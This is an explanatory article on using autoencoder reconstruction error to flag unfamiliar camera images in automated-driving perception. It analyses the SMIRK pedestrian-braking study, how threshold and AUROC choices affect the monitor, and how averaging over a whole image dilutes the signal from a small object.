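# Autoencoder reconstruction error for detecting unfamiliar camera images, and the curse of dimensionality

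## How an autoencoder is used to check camera input

An autoencoder is a neural network that compresses an input and then rebuilds it. Engineers train one on the kind of images that a camera system should handle, then measure how accurately it rebuilds each new image. A poor reconstruction suggests that the image is unlike the training data and that the rest of the system may be unreliable on it. Researchers call this method anomaly detection, novelty detection or out-of-distribution detection. All three terms describe much the same task of separating inliers, which resemble the training data, from outliers, which do not.

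The method performed disappointingly in SMIRK, a simulated pedestrian-braking system. The error over a whole image hardly changed when a strange object appeared. In *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe*, the system's engineers, Borg, Henriksson and colleagues (2022), attributed this to the curse of dimensionality, a collective name for the difficulties that arise as data gain dimensions. Judging that explanation requires knowing what the error measures and what it has to achieve.

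### Why a detector needs a warning

An image-recognition network returns an answer for every image, including images its training did not prepare it for. *Autoencoder-based Semantic Novelty Detection* (Rausch, Motamedi Sedeh and Zhang, 2021) gives the example of a traffic-sign classifier, which assigns every camera image to one of the sign classes it was trained on.

The network's own confidence is a poor guide to whether an image is unfamiliar. Classifiers usually compute confidence with a softmax, a formula that turns raw scores into positive shares adding up to one. Because the shares are relative, an image of something outside the known classes may match one class weakly and the others hardly at all, and that class still gets most of the total. Nitsch, Itkina and colleagues (2020) give this as one reason driving networks can be highly confident about outliers, in *Out-of-Distribution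 Detection for Automotive Perception*.

Unfamiliar images can turn up in ordinary driving. Mosin, Staron and colleagues (2022) note in *Comparing autoencoder-based approaches for anomaly detection in highway driving scenario images* that a sign classifier trained in Europe will fail in America. The survey by Wörmann, Bogdoll and colleagues (2022), *Knowledge Augmented Machine Learning with Applications in Autonomous Driving*, describes evidence that a lack of variety in pedestrian datasets has limited how well pedestrian detectors work on new data. Such failures can happen while every part works as designed, so the car industry covers them in a separate safety standard, ISO 21448, known as SOTIF. *Performance Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection on Various Trained Neural Networks* (2021) follows the SOTIF process, identifies driving in environments unlike the training data as a major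 hazard, and recommends a safety requirement that developers include a monitor.

Such a monitor, called a safety cage, rejects a perception result when the input looks unlike the training data. What happens next depends on the vehicle function. Henriksson, Berger and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Structured Evaluation of Deep Neural Network Supervisors*, propose switching to a "safe track", simpler software without machine learning that engineers can certify by conventional means. Rausch and colleagues also suggest recording the rejected data so that developers can extend the training set. In SMIRK, the cage can only prevent braking, which it does by rejecting the image.

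An autoencoder is also a neural network, and Henriksson and colleagues raise the concern of using one opaque component to check another. They reply that safety engineers commonly use redundancy, meaning two independently built components with similar functions. Redundancy helps here only to the extent that the two networks fail on different images, which engineers have to test.

### From image to error

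A computer stores a colour image as a long list of numbers, three for each pixel. Henriksson and colleagues scaled their driving images down to 320 by 192 pixels, which still makes 184,320 numbers. The first half of an autoencoder, the encoder, compresses this list to, say, a thousand numbers, called the bottleneck. The second half, the decoder, expands the bottleneck back to the original length.

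A thousand numbers cannot store 184,320 independent values, so the copy is only approximate. The network can still copy well if it exploits regularities in the images: the sky is above the road, lane markings converge towards the horizon, and neighbouring pixels mostly have similar colours. It should copy an image poorly if the image breaks these regularities.

The network's weights start out random. The training program feeds in an image, compares the network's copy with the original, and slightly adjusts the weights of the encoder and decoder together to shrink the difference. It repeats this over the whole training set, usually many times. Each image serves as its own correct answer, so nobody has to label the images. The training set contains only inliers, which Mosin and colleagues consider a large practical advantage for cars, because abnormal driving situations are rare and dangerous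 to collect. After training, the weights stay fixed, and each new camera image passes through the network once.

The usual measure of the difference is the mean squared error. Bouman and Heskes (2025), in *Autoencoders for Anomaly Detection are Unreliable*, write it in the standard form:

E(x) = (1/n) · Σⱼ (xⱼ − x̂ⱼ)²

This formula gives the reconstruction error, where n is the number of values in the image, xⱼ is one of those values, x̂ⱼ is the matching value in the copy, and the sum runs over all n values. Squaring keeps positive and negative differences from cancelling. It also gives large differences extra weight, so one value that is off by 0.4 adds as much to the sum as 400 values each off by 0.02.

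A made-up greyscale image of four pixels, where 0 is black and 1 is white, is enough to show the arithmetic. Suppose brightness rises steadily from left to right in every training image.

| | Pixel 1 | Pixel 2 | Pixel 3 | Pixel 4 | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inlier | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.80 | |
| Its copy | 0.22 | 0.38 | 0.61 | 0.79 | 0.00025 |
| Outlier | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.10 | |
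| Its copy | 0.22 | 0.38 | 0.61 | 0.50 | 0.0402 |

For the inlier, the absolute differences are 0.02, 0.02, 0.01 and 0.01. Their squares add up to 0.0010, and dividing by four gives an error of 0.00025. The outlier's fourth pixel is dark, but the decoder has only ever produced bright pixels in that position, and it outputs a halfway value of 0.50. That difference of 0.40 contributes 0.16 to a sum of squares of 0.1609, so the outlier's error is about 160 times the inlier's.

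### Origins of the method

The method is older than its use in driving, and Rausch and colleagues credit the basic principle to Japkowicz and colleagues. An and Cho's *Variational Autoencoder based Anomaly Detection using Reconstruction Probability* (2015) describes it as an existing algorithm and a rival to the paper's own method, which replaces the error with a probability. Borg and colleagues credit An and Cho with the error score itself, but the score predates their paper. Richter and Roy's *Safe Visual Navigation via Deep Learning and Novelty Detection* (2017) used the idea on a robot, where the autoencoder was effectively a safety cage. The robot steered by a neural network in familiar types of surroundings, 50% faster than a cautious baseline policy, and went back to safe behaviour when the autoencoder marked the view as novel.

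### From error to decision

A safety cage must accept or reject each image, so engineers choose a threshold, and the cage rejects every image whose error exceeds it. Seldon's *Auto-Encoder*, the ready-made detector that SMIRK used, takes this threshold as a setting.

In the four-pixel example, any threshold between 0.00025 and 0.0402 separates the two images. The reconstruction errors of real inliers and outliers usually overlap, so lowering the threshold reduces misses (accepted outliers) but increases false alarms (rejected inliers). In SMIRK, a false alarm can leave a real pedestrian without emergency braking, though the driver may still brake. A miss can make the car brake hard for a traffic cone, and Borg and colleagues judged that a driver would have no chance to counteract that.

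Nobody can list in advance the outliers that a car will meet, so a common approach is to set the threshold from the training images alone. Rausch and colleagues, reproducing the method of Richter and Roy, used the 99th percentile of the training errors, which rejects 1% of the training images. The rate will often be somewhat higher on new inliers because the weights were fitted to the training images, and this approach does not control the rate of missed outliers. If the cage checks every image from a camera that delivers ten a second, a 1% rate means a false alarm every ten seconds on average. An and Cho complained that there is no objective cut-off for the reconstruction error, and using a percentile still requires an arbitrary choice of false-alarm rate.

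Researchers often avoid choosing a threshold by reporting the AUROC, or "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve". It equals the probability that a randomly drawn outlier scores higher than a randomly drawn inlier, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The AUROC depends only on the ranking of the scores and summarises performance over every possible threshold, but a vehicle has to use a single threshold.

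A bad detector can therefore have a high AUROC. Suppose half of the outliers score above every inlier, while the other half score higher than 80% of the inliers and lower than the remaining 20%. The AUROC is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.9. But a threshold low enough to catch the second half of the outliers also rejects a fifth of the inliers, and a threshold above that half's scores misses half of the outliers.

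Real detectors can have a high AUROC and still miss many outliers at a low false-alarm rate. Humblot-Renaux, Escalera and Moeslund (2023), in *Beyond AUROC & co. for evaluating out-of-distribution detection performance*, tested ODIN, a detector based on a classifier's softmax confidence. The inliers were small photographs of animals and vehicles. Against photographs of house numbers, ODIN's AUROC was 0.899, but at the threshold that wrongly rejected 5% of the inliers, it missed 50.9% of the house numbers. At the same threshold, it missed only 4.3% of another outlier set, drawn from the image collection Tiny ImageNet. Benchmarks often hide this unevenness because they treat each outlier set as a separate task and may allow each its own threshold. Henriksson and colleagues got a similar result with a plain softmax score, which had an AUROC of 0.857 but caught only 28% of outliers at 5% false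 alarms. Neither detector was an autoencoder, but the same arithmetic applies to any score, including reconstruction error.

Humblot-Renaux and colleagues point out that a perfect AUROC guarantees only that at least one threshold separates the familiar and unfamiliar test images without error, so the gap between the two groups' scores may still be tiny. Henriksson and colleagues trained a variational autoencoder, a probabilistic type of autoencoder, on sunny highway scenes. It reached an AUROC of 1 against both fog and city streets, but the city scores were much closer to the scores for sunny highway scenes than the fog scores were.

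### The two premises

For the reconstruction error to work as a warning, two things have to be true:

1. The autoencoder rebuilds inliers well, including inliers that were not in the training set.
2. It rebuilds outliers worse, by a margin larger than the inliers' own spread.

The margin matters because familiar images do not all have the same error. A road lined with trees, for example, has more fine detail to copy than a road through open fields. If inlier errors range from 0.001 to 0.005, an outlier that adds 0.001 to the error of an otherwise ordinary picture can still fall within that range. Bouman and Heskes state the strict version of the requirement, which is that a perfect detector scores every outlier higher than every inlier. A working safety cage can tolerate some overlap, but an outlier's error must still be compared with the spread of the inlier errors, not just their average.

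An autoencoder is trained only to copy inliers accurately, and no term in the error formula rewards a bad copy of an outlier. Engineers hope the narrow bottleneck will make it copy outliers badly, but often it doesn't. *Improving Reconstruction Autoencoder Out-of-distribution Detection with Mahalanobis Distance* (2018) reports autoencoders that rebuilt some outliers with less error than many inliers, so no threshold could classify both correctly. In *When Does Unsupervised Learning Succeed or Fail?*, Yamaç, Mustu and colleagues (2026) describe two opposite problems. An autoencoder with too much capacity can copy outliers as well as inliers, while one with too little loses legitimate variation among the inliers and copies them badly. Widening the bottleneck to fix the second problem can cause the first.

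### Image-wide changes and unfamiliar objects

Whether the margin is large enough depends heavily on the kind of outlier. Mosin and colleagues divide outliers in driving images into context anomalies (image-wide changes) and semantic anomalies (unfamiliar objects). A context anomaly is a change of weather or landscape, such as fog, or a city when the training data showed only highway. It usually alters a large part of the picture and can be detected from the overall colour and texture. A semantic anomaly is an unknown object, or a known one with an unfamiliar type, colour, position or orientation. It usually occupies a small part of an otherwise normal picture and can be detected only from local information. The size of the affected area matters because the reconstruction error is averaged over all pixels.

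How much of an image changes does not show how dangerous the change is. Rausch and colleagues illustrate this with two similar pictures of a zebra crossing, one in which the car may drive on and one in which it has to stop for pedestrians. A change of light over the whole scene could produce a larger difference in pixel values without requiring any change in driving. A score that reacts to image-wide changes may therefore still be useless for detecting the objects a braking system most needs to catch, so success with fog is weak evidence of success with a strange object on the road. Mosin and colleagues reviewed earlier tests of autoencoders as safety cages for cars and found that those tests had considered only context anomalies.

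## The pedestrian-braking study in which whole images failed

SMIRK is a demonstrator that Swedish companies and research organisations built to show how engineers might argue that a machine-learning component is safe. It runs only in ESI Pro-SiVIC, a driving simulator. The research institute RISE publishes the code under an open licence and warns users never to run it in a real vehicle. The paper by Borg and colleagues first circulated in 2022 and appeared in the *Software Quality Journal* in 2023. Both versions give the same account of the whole-image failure.

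SMIRK may operate only on single-lane country roads through open green fields, in clear daytime weather, at up to 70 km/h, with no other traffic and at most one pedestrian.

### How SMIRK decides to brake

The simulated car has a radar and a forward-facing camera that takes 752-by-480-pixel images. The radar tracks objects ahead, and SMIRK estimates the time to collision, assuming the car and the object keep their current speed and direction. When that time falls below four seconds, SMIRK passes the latest camera image to YOLOv5, an open-source neural network that finds objects and draws a rectangle, called a bounding box, around each one. Borg and colleagues trained it to find only pedestrians.

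If YOLOv5 reports a pedestrian, the autoencoder checks the input. Hand-written rules then check for physically implausible detections, such as a pedestrian flying through the air. SMIRK brakes only if the detection passes both checks, and it always brakes with full force.

Because the autoencoder can only cancel YOLOv5's detections, it can remove false positives, such as a traffic cone mistaken for a person, but it can't recover pedestrians that YOLOv5 missed. It can also cancel correct detections, so its usefulness depends on how many pedestrians it loses for each false positive it removes.

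### The pedestrians and the shapes

The simulator's catalogue supplied eight human figures and five geometric shapes. The shapes served as outliers that could appear on the road but should not trigger the brakes. Borg and colleagues divided the figures and shapes among three data sets so that none appeared in more than one.

| Data set | Pedestrians | Shapes |
|---|---|---|
| Development | Man in casual clothes, woman in business casual, man in business clothes | Cylinder |
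| Internal test | Woman in casual clothes, man in business casual | Sphere, cone |
| Verification | Woman in business clothes, child, male construction worker | Cube, pyramid |

The developers trained the networks on about 80% of the development set and used the rest, the validation images, to make choices such as where to set thresholds. They checked their own work on the internal test set. Engineers who had not worked on the development then ran the verification.

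Each human figure went through 616 scripted scenarios. In most of them the figure crossed the road from either side, at speeds of 1 to 4 metres per second and at various angles and distances. In the rest it moved along the road, towards the car or away from it. Each shape had only 20 scenarios, in which it crossed at right angles, 10 to 100 metres ahead. The car stood still, so the background was nearly the same in every picture, and Borg and colleagues mention only moving clouds as an exception.

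Cylinders made up 0.23% of the development images. The engineers found that YOLOv5 needed these examples to learn to distinguish pedestrians from shapes. They do not say whether they removed the cylinders before training the autoencoder. If the cylinders were left in, they were not strictly outliers, though the other four shapes were.

### From the whole image to a crop

At first the engineers gave the autoencoder the whole camera image. This looked promising for image-wide changes such as nightfall and heavy fog, which are both outside SMIRK's permitted conditions. It did not work for shapes, because their reconstruction errors were too close to those of inliers. The engineers wrote that the anomalies are "dwarfed by the background information", and cited a 2012 survey of outlier detection to link this problem to the curse of dimensionality.

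They then gave the autoencoder only pixels in and around the bounding box, and tried three ways of cutting them out:

- a square centred on the middle pixel
- the entire box, padded with grey to make a square
- the contents of the box, stretched to a rectangle with the average proportions of a pedestrian in the development set

The stretched crop worked best, and SMIRK uses it. Borg and colleagues publish no figures for the other two.

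The encoder has three convolutional layers, which slide small filters across the picture, and a final layer that reduces their output to a bottleneck of 1,024 values. The engineers stopped at 1,024 to save memory on the graphics processor. They report that the bottleneck compresses the input by 96.66%, which implies an input of about 30,700 values. If the crops were in colour, each had about 10,200 pixels, just under 3% of the pixels in the camera image.

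SMIRK rejects a crop when its reconstruction error exceeds 0.004. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, this corresponds to a typical difference of about 0.06 between a pixel value and its reconstruction. The engineers chose the threshold so that the number of rejected validation images roughly equalled the number of outliers in the validation set. This makes misses (accepted cylinders) about as common as false alarms (rejected pedestrians).

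This method needs examples of outliers, unlike setting the threshold at a percentile of the training errors. SMIRK had few such examples, all of them cylinders. If cylinders were as common among the 27,843 validation images as in the whole development set, the threshold depended on only about 64 cylinder images.

### What the crops achieved

Borg and colleagues score each YOLOv5 detection by dividing the area that its bounding box shares with the true one by the total area that the two boxes cover. They count the detection as correct if the result is at least 0.5, and as a false positive otherwise. False positives therefore include both a box round a cone and a badly fitting box round a real person. A pedestrian counts as missed only if SMIRK reports no box for them at all.

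The following table gives the results for objects within 80 metres.

| Data set | Images | False positives, YOLOv5 alone | With autoencoder | Missed pedestrians, YOLOv5 alone | With autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal test | 105,588 | 444 | 13 | 173 | 193 |
| Verification | 158,066 | 330 | 23 | 210 | 2,972 |

SMIRK's requirements allow false positives in at most 0.1% of images within 80 metres. YOLOv5 alone exceeded this limit on both sets, with rates of 0.42% and 0.21%. The autoencoder reduced these rates to 0.012% and 0.015%.

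It rejected every shape that YOLOv5 had mistaken for a pedestrian. The remaining false positives were badly fitting boxes around real people, for whom the car should brake anyway.

Subtracting the images of human figures from the published totals leaves exactly 1,000 images of shapes in each set. YOLOv5 mistook 688 for pedestrians in the internal test and 456 in the verification, and the autoencoder rejected all 1,144. But these images come from at most 80 scripted runs at ten images a second, so many must be almost identical. Borg and colleagues list pyramids but not cubes among the verification false positives, so few or no cubes may have reached the autoencoder.

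The engineers also tested the complete system with a moving car. SMIRK never braked in the 13 scenarios where a shape was on a collision course. In 25 others the object was a pedestrian, and SMIRK braked every time, at the first image after the radar's warning. It avoided a collision in all of these except two, in which the pedestrian started only 15 or 20 metres ahead. The system also succeeded when the engineers repeated the scenarios with random changes of up to 10% in the settings.

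### The cost in missed pedestrians

On the internal test set, the autoencoder removed 431 false positives and added only 20 missed pedestrians. On the verification set, it removed 307 false positives but added 2,762 missed pedestrians, about nine for every false positive removed.

The new misses are very unevenly distributed. Borg and colleagues report the verification results separately for men, women and children, here at all distances:

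| Group | Missed, YOLOv5 alone | Missed, with autoencoder | New misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Male | 54 | 2,600 | 2,546 |
| Female | 74 | 87 | 13 |
| Children | 4,126 | 4,329 | 203 |

Most of the missed children were more than 80 metres away, where a child covers only a few pixels and YOLOv5 often detects nothing. The large number of misses therefore has little to do with the autoencoder.

The male group accounts for 92% of the new misses, and it appears to consist entirely of the construction worker. Borg and colleagues do not say this, but he is the only adult man in the verification data, and the group's 69,292 images are almost exactly a third of those with human figures. The woman and the child were also absent from training, yet the autoencoder rejected few of their images. His work clothes are a likely reason that it treated him as an outlier, even though a braking system has to protect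 him. The autoencoder had learned to copy three adults in casual and business clothes, and he probably looked less like them than the woman and the child did.

The same tables show that all 2,762 new misses were within 50 metres. One table in the paper gives the total number of misses within 50 metres as 2,972, the same as the total within 80 metres, while two others give 2,927. The lower figure fits the other counts, because YOLOv5 alone had missed 165 pedestrians within 50 metres, and correct detections there then fell by 2,762, from 86,847 to 84,085. YOLOv5 alone had also missed 45 pedestrians between 50 and 80 metres, which brings the total within 80 metres to 2,972.

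SMIRK's requirements allow the system to miss pedestrians in at most 7% of images within 50 metres. With the autoencoder, it misses 3.2% overall, which Borg and colleagues count as a pass. It would probably fail if the construction worker were assessed separately. If he appears in a third of the close images, as he does in the whole set, the new misses alone amount to about 8.3% of his close images. The paper's discussion of errors covers distant children and partly hidden pedestrians but does not mention the male group.

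Another requirement, as written, allows more than one miss in at most 1% of five-image sequences within 80 metres. The autoencoder raised this share from 0.13% to 2.3%. Borg and colleagues count this as a pass too, because their results table applies a limit of 3%.

SMIRK follows the policy "once an anomaly, always an anomaly", so an object that the autoencoder has rejected once stays rejected. This helps with a cone whose error fluctuates around the threshold, but it also means that a single high error for a pedestrian can rule out emergency braking for the rest of the encounter. Four of the 25 pedestrian scenarios in the driving tests featured the construction worker, and SMIRK braked in all four. This gives some reassurance, but four runs are too few to rule out a failure that affects roughly one close image in twelve.

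### Why SMIRK does not check nearby objects

Even with crops, the autoencoder did poorly at close range. The engineers plotted the reconstruction errors of cylinders and pedestrians in the validation images, first at all distances and then without the objects nearer than 10, 20 and 30 metres. The errors did not convincingly separate cylinders from pedestrians across all distances, but they did so very accurately beyond 30 metres.

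They chose to check only objects at least 10 metres away. A 30-metre limit would have made the check more accurate, but it would also have switched the safety cage off more often. The 10-metre limit matters most at low speed. A car approaching a stationary object at 9 km/h is 10 metres away four seconds before impact, so at any lower speed the object is already too close to be checked when the radar gives its warning. At higher speeds, the object is normally checked earlier.

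Borg and colleagues attribute the failure to a shortage of close-up training images, which they consider natural on country roads, where most pedestrians are further away. This is plausible, because an autoencoder trained on few close-ups may reconstruct a nearby pedestrian as badly as a shape. But they do not report retraining the autoencoder with more close-ups.

The amount of detail may also have contributed. Based on the camera's dimensions, an adult 1.7 metres tall is about 19 pixels high at 80 metres and about 150 at 10 metres. Stretching the distant figure to the size of the crop produces a smooth picture with little fine detail. The nearby figure keeps the edges and creases of its clothes, which are harder to reconstruct from a bottleneck of 1,024 values. More close-ups in training would only partly reduce this difficulty.

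### What the study cannot show

Borg and colleagues report the whole-image result in two sentences, as an observation from development. For whole images, they publish no reconstruction errors, AUROC or number of images tested, either for fog and nightfall or for shapes. Readers therefore cannot tell whether the errors of inliers and outliers overlapped completely or just too much to set a safe threshold.

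The success of the crops also does not show why whole images failed. Cropping reduced the number of values, removed most of the background and made the object fill most of the picture. Stretching the crops also made near and distant objects the same size. Any of these changes could have helped, and the engineers did not test them separately. Shrinking the whole image to about 30,700 values would be an informative test, because it would reduce the number of dimensions as much as cropping did while keeping the object's share of the picture just as small as before.

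All the evidence comes from one simulator, with hardly any variation in the background. That should have made the whole-image task easier, because an autoencoder can learn to copy a nearly constant scene very accurately, leaving little variation among the inliers that could hide a shape. Real roads, with changing trees, buildings and light, would probably be harder. The crops benefited too, because their remaining background was always the same road and few fields. Plain geometric shapes are also a limited test for a system that may meet animals or fallen cargo.

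The crops also exclude most of the sky and landscape, where fog and darkness are most visible, and Borg and colleagues report no test of the final version on foggy or dark images. They expect future designs to combine several selections from the image.

### Later work by the same group

Jens Henriksson, who designed SMIRK's outlier detector, wrote his doctoral thesis on *Outlier Detection as a Safety Measure for Safety Critical Deep Learning* (2023). He found that the scores of inliers and outliers became increasingly similar as the research group moved from small photographs to complex road scenes. Methods that had worked on the small photographs often needed considerable tuning. This fits the whole-image failure but is weak evidence about its cause, because road scenes differ from small photographs in much more than their number of pixels, and the thesis covers several kinds of detector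 besides autoencoders.

The group's next study of driving images used a different score. In *Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Detection Performance on Autonomous Driving Datasets*, Henriksson, Berger and colleagues (2024) worked with networks that assign every pixel to one of 19 classes, such as road or car. For each pixel, they calculated the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far the network's 19 output values are from those typical of the predicted class, allowing for how the values normally vary together. Because every pixel gets its own score, a small object does not have to change an average over the whole image to be detected.

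They tested three networks on four sets of real driving images. Rejecting the pixels with large distances greatly reduced the share of wrong classifications but left more of the image unclassified. The paper lists "vanishing distance metrics and irrelevant parameters" among the difficulties of high-dimensional data but does not compare the new score with reconstruction error.

RISE's *SMILE IV*, the successor to the project that produced SMIRK, is adapting the safety architecture for transport robots in factories and delivery robots in public spaces.

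## Why averaging over an image hides a small object

An autoencoder can copy a strange object very badly and still get a low error for the whole image, because the average mixes the object's large error with smaller errors from the rest of the image. This effect, called dilution, could explain why detection on whole images failed in SMIRK even if the autoencoder copied the shapes badly. The harm from dilution depends on both the object's size and how much the background's errors vary from one image to the next.

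### How much a small object adds

Suppose an unfamiliar object fills a fraction f of an image and raises the average error of the pixels it covers by D, compared with the familiar scene behind it. If the autoencoder reconstructs the other pixels as before, the average error of the whole image rises by f × D. An object that fills 1% of the image and raises the error there by 0.02 therefore raises the image's average error by only 0.0002.

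A strange object will also change the rest of the reconstruction at least slightly, because the bottleneck encodes the whole image at once. It can spoil the copy of the road around it, and this would make the object easier to detect than the formula suggests.

The rise matters only in comparison with the spread of the inlier errors. Let s be the standard deviation of those errors, a measure of how far they typically lie from their average. The separation is the rise in units of s:

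separation = f · D / s

The separation fixes the AUROC if the errors of inliers and outliers both follow a normal distribution (the bell curve) with the same standard deviation s. Draw one outlier and one inlier at random. The difference between their errors is f × D on average, and its standard deviation is s × √2, because both images vary. The outlier scores higher whenever this difference is positive, which happens with probability

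AUROC = Φ(separation / √2)

Here Φ(z) is the probability that a normally distributed value lies less than z standard deviations above its average. A separation of 0 gives an AUROC of 0.5, a separation of 1 gives 0.76, and 3 gives 0.98.

Fog is easier to detect than a small object because it fills the whole image, so f in the formula is 1. If s is 0.0002, fog that raises the error everywhere by 0.001 produces a separation of 5. An object that fills 1% of the image would have to raise its local error by 0.1, a hundred times as much, to produce the same separation.

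### A figure 25 metres away

SMIRK's camera has a 45-degree angle of view. At a distance of 25 metres, its image covers a width of 20.7 metres, so each metre spans about 36 pixels. A figure 1.7 metres tall and half a metre wide covers about 62 by 18 pixels, which is about 1,120 of the image's 360,960 pixels, or 0.31%. This is small even by the standards of factory inspection, where many defects are scratches or small holes. *Novel Anomaly Detection Scenarios and Evaluation Metrics* (2026) classes anomalies as small if they average less than 1% of the image area.

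Borg and colleagues published no errors for whole images, so this example assumes values for D and s. D is 0.02, which corresponds to a typical difference of about 0.14 between a pixel and its copy if brightness runs from 0 to 1, and s is 0.0002. With these values, the figure raises the image's error by 0.000062, the separation is 0.31, and the AUROC is about 0.59. A threshold that rejects 1% of inliers would detect only about 2% of such objects.

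Now suppose the autoencoder receives a crop that the object half fills. Errors vary more between crops than between whole images, because each crop has fewer pixels to average over and the pedestrian's clothes and posture affect more of them. So let s be 0.003, fifteen times its value for whole images. The object raises the crop's error by 0.01, which gives a separation of 3.3 and an AUROC of about 0.99. At 1% false alarms, the detector would catch about 84% of the objects.

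The assumed spread for crops is probably too high. SMIRK accepted nearly all of the validation pedestrians with a threshold of 0.004, which would hardly be possible if their errors varied by 0.003. But the comparison does not depend on the exact figure. Cropping raises the object's share of the picture from 0.31% to 50%, a factor of about 160, so it helps as long as the spread grows by less than that.

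Dilution gets much worse with distance. Doubling the distance to an object halves its height and width in the image, so f falls with the square of the distance. The following table uses the same assumed D and s for the whole image.

| Distance | Pixels covered | Share of image | Separation | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 m | 7,000 | 1.9% | 1.9 | 0.91 |
| 25 m | 1,120 | 0.31% | 0.31 | 0.59 |
| 50 m | 280 | 0.08% | 0.08 | 0.52 |
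| 80 m | 110 | 0.03% | 0.03 | 0.51 |

The faster a car is moving, the farther away an object is when the car must judge the image. At SMIRK's top speed of 70 km/h, a stationary object is 78 metres away when the radar gives its warning four seconds before a collision. At that distance, the whole-image error would be close to chance at telling unfamiliar images from familiar ones.

### When more pixels help

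The same example gives a very different result if each pixel's error varies independently of the others, so the number of pixels alone does not explain why averaging hides a small object.

Suppose the error of each pixel varies independently from image to image, with a standard deviation of 0.005. These variations largely cancel in an average because some pixels come out worse than usual while others come out better. Averaging n independent values divides the standard deviation by √n, so for 360,960 pixels it falls to 0.005 / 601, or about 0.000008. The figure at 25 metres still raises the average by only 0.000062, but this is now about 7.5 standard deviations, which almost any sensible threshold would detect.

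If errors are independent, the effect of extra pixels depends on where they come from. Doubling a camera's resolution in each direction gives both the object and the background four times as many pixels. The object's share of the image stays the same and the spread halves, so the separation doubles. If the camera instead captures four times as much scenery at the old resolution, the object's share falls to a quarter of what it was. The spread still halves, so the separation halves.

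*Latent Anomaly Knowledge Excavation* (2026), a paper on finding industrial defects, overlooks this difference. Its derivation increases the number of image patches while keeping the number of abnormal patches fixed, and shows that the average score approaches that of a normal image. The paper describes this as increasing resolution, but higher resolution would also divide the defect into more patches. The derivation also leaves out the spread of the average score, which shrinks as more independent values are averaged.

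INP-Former detects factory defects by reconstructing features computed by another neural network instead of raw pixels. In *Reproducing INP-Former*, Liang and Osorio Rivera (2026) doubled the width and height of its input, which raised the AUROC from 0.992 to 0.997 on MVTec AD, a standard collection of product photographs. This contradicts the idea that more pixels always make detection harder, but it does not test the averaging formula directly, because finer detail also gives the network better features.

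### Background errors that move together

Averaging cannot cancel variations that all pixels share. If a cloud makes the whole scene slightly harder for the autoencoder to copy, every pixel's error rises a little, and the average rises by the same amount no matter how many pixels the image has.

Let σ be the standard deviation of a single pixel's error, and let ρ be the average correlation between the errors of two different pixels. A correlation of 0 means that the errors have no tendency to rise and fall together, and 1 means that they do so perfectly. For a large image, the spread of the average is approximately

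s = σ · √(1/n + ρ)

The 1/n term shrinks as the number of pixels grows, but ρ stays the same, so the spread approaches σ√ρ.

An average correlation of just 0.0016 between pixels is enough to cut the separation for the figure at 25 metres from 7.5 to 0.31. With σ at 0.005, that correlation produces the spread of 0.0002 assumed earlier. Averaging the 360,960 pixels then reduces noise no more than averaging about 625 independent values would.

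On real roads, several things could produce such correlations. Changes in light affect the whole scene, roadside trees make thousands of pixels harder to reconstruct at once, and heavy traffic adds edges and reflections across much of the picture. These conditions are all familiar, yet they change the image's error.

*Robust Logical Anomaly Detection under Capture Shifts via Synthetic Anomalies* (2026) measured how well several detectors found anomalies after entire pictures were darkened. With brightness reduced by 60%, the AUROC of one detector, CSAD, fell from 0.977 to 0.744, while PatchCore's fell only from 0.754 to 0.727. The scores of normal and abnormal pictures shifted by different amounts at each level of darkness. Within each test, however, all the pictures were equally dark. A car has to judge both bright and dark scenes with one threshold, so the shifts would also widen the spread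 of its inlier scores. The experiment shows that light can disturb anomaly scores, but it does not measure how large ρ is for SMIRK, because these detectors do not use an autoencoder's whole-image error.

This explanation is harder to apply to SMIRK because its background is nearly constant, but the pedestrians may have made the error vary. Suppose the autoencoder copies a familiar pedestrian slightly worse than the empty road, with an extra error of 0.01 on the pixels the pedestrian covers. This adds 0.00019 to the error of the whole image when the pedestrian is at 10 metres, but only 0.000008 at 50 metres. An unfamiliar shape at 25 metres, with twice the extra error per pixel, adds 0.00006. The shape would score lower than the familiar pedestrian at 10 metres, and the whole-image error would mostly measure how close the object was. Stretching every crop to the same size removes much of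 this variation.

### Finding a few unusual values among many

Statisticians have studied a simplified version of the problem. A detector receives n independent values, each normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. Most have an average of zero, but k of them, in unknown positions, have an average of μ. The detector has to decide whether any values are shifted. In the camera example with independent errors, n is 360,960 and μ is 4, because the object raises the error of its pixels by 0.02, four times the standard deviation of the errors.

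Summing the values gives the same ranking as averaging them. The shifted values raise the sum by kμ, while chance moves it up or down by about √n, so the separation is kμ/√n. A moderate shift is therefore visible only if k is at least comparable to √n, which is 601 here. Similarly, Donoho and Jin (2004) prove in *Higher criticism for detecting sparse heterogeneous mixtures* that Fisher's method, a classical way of adding up the evidence from many tests, fails for large n if the number of shifted values grows more slowly than √n and the shifts are no larger than √(2 ln n).

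That last expression is roughly the largest value that noise alone produces. For 360,960 independent values it is 5.06, and only about 7% of images without an object would contain a higher value. A detector can therefore use the maximum instead of the sum. The object's pixels average 4 but also vary, so about 14% of them exceed 5.06, and one such pixel is enough to detect the object.

| Distance | Object's pixels | Separation of the sum | Object's pixels above 5.06 |
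|---|---|---|---|
| 25 m | 1,120 | 7.5 | 162 |
| 50 m | 280 | 1.9 | 40 |
| 80 m | 110 | 0.7 | 16 |

At 25 metres both methods work. At 80 metres the sum is nearly useless, while the maximum still detects the object easily. *Latent Anomaly Knowledge Excavation* recommends the maximum for this reason and describes its signal as independent of the size of the background. This claim is slightly too strong, because the largest noise value grows with the number of pixels, though very slowly. A hundred times as many pixels would raise it only from 5.06 to 5.90.

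The maximum is less useful when many values are shifted but none by much. Donoho and Jin simulated a million values and shifted a thousand of them by 2.04. This raises the sum by only about two standard deviations. The maximum also does poorly, because noise alone reaches about 5.26, and in roughly half of all samples no shifted value exceeds that.

Lowering the cut-off to 4.07 makes the shift much easier to detect. Noise alone puts about 23 of the million values above this cut-off, with a standard deviation of about 5. The shifted values add about 21 more, an excess of more than four standard deviations, so the count is unusual even though none of the values is unusual on its own.

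Higher criticism is a method that searches for such an excess without knowing the best cut-off in advance. The name comes from the statistician John Tukey, who told of a young psychologist proud of finding 11 significant results among 250 tests at the 5% level, when chance alone would produce 12.5. Donoho and Jin extend this comparison to a whole range of levels:

HC = max over α of √n · (observed share − α) / √(α(1 − α))

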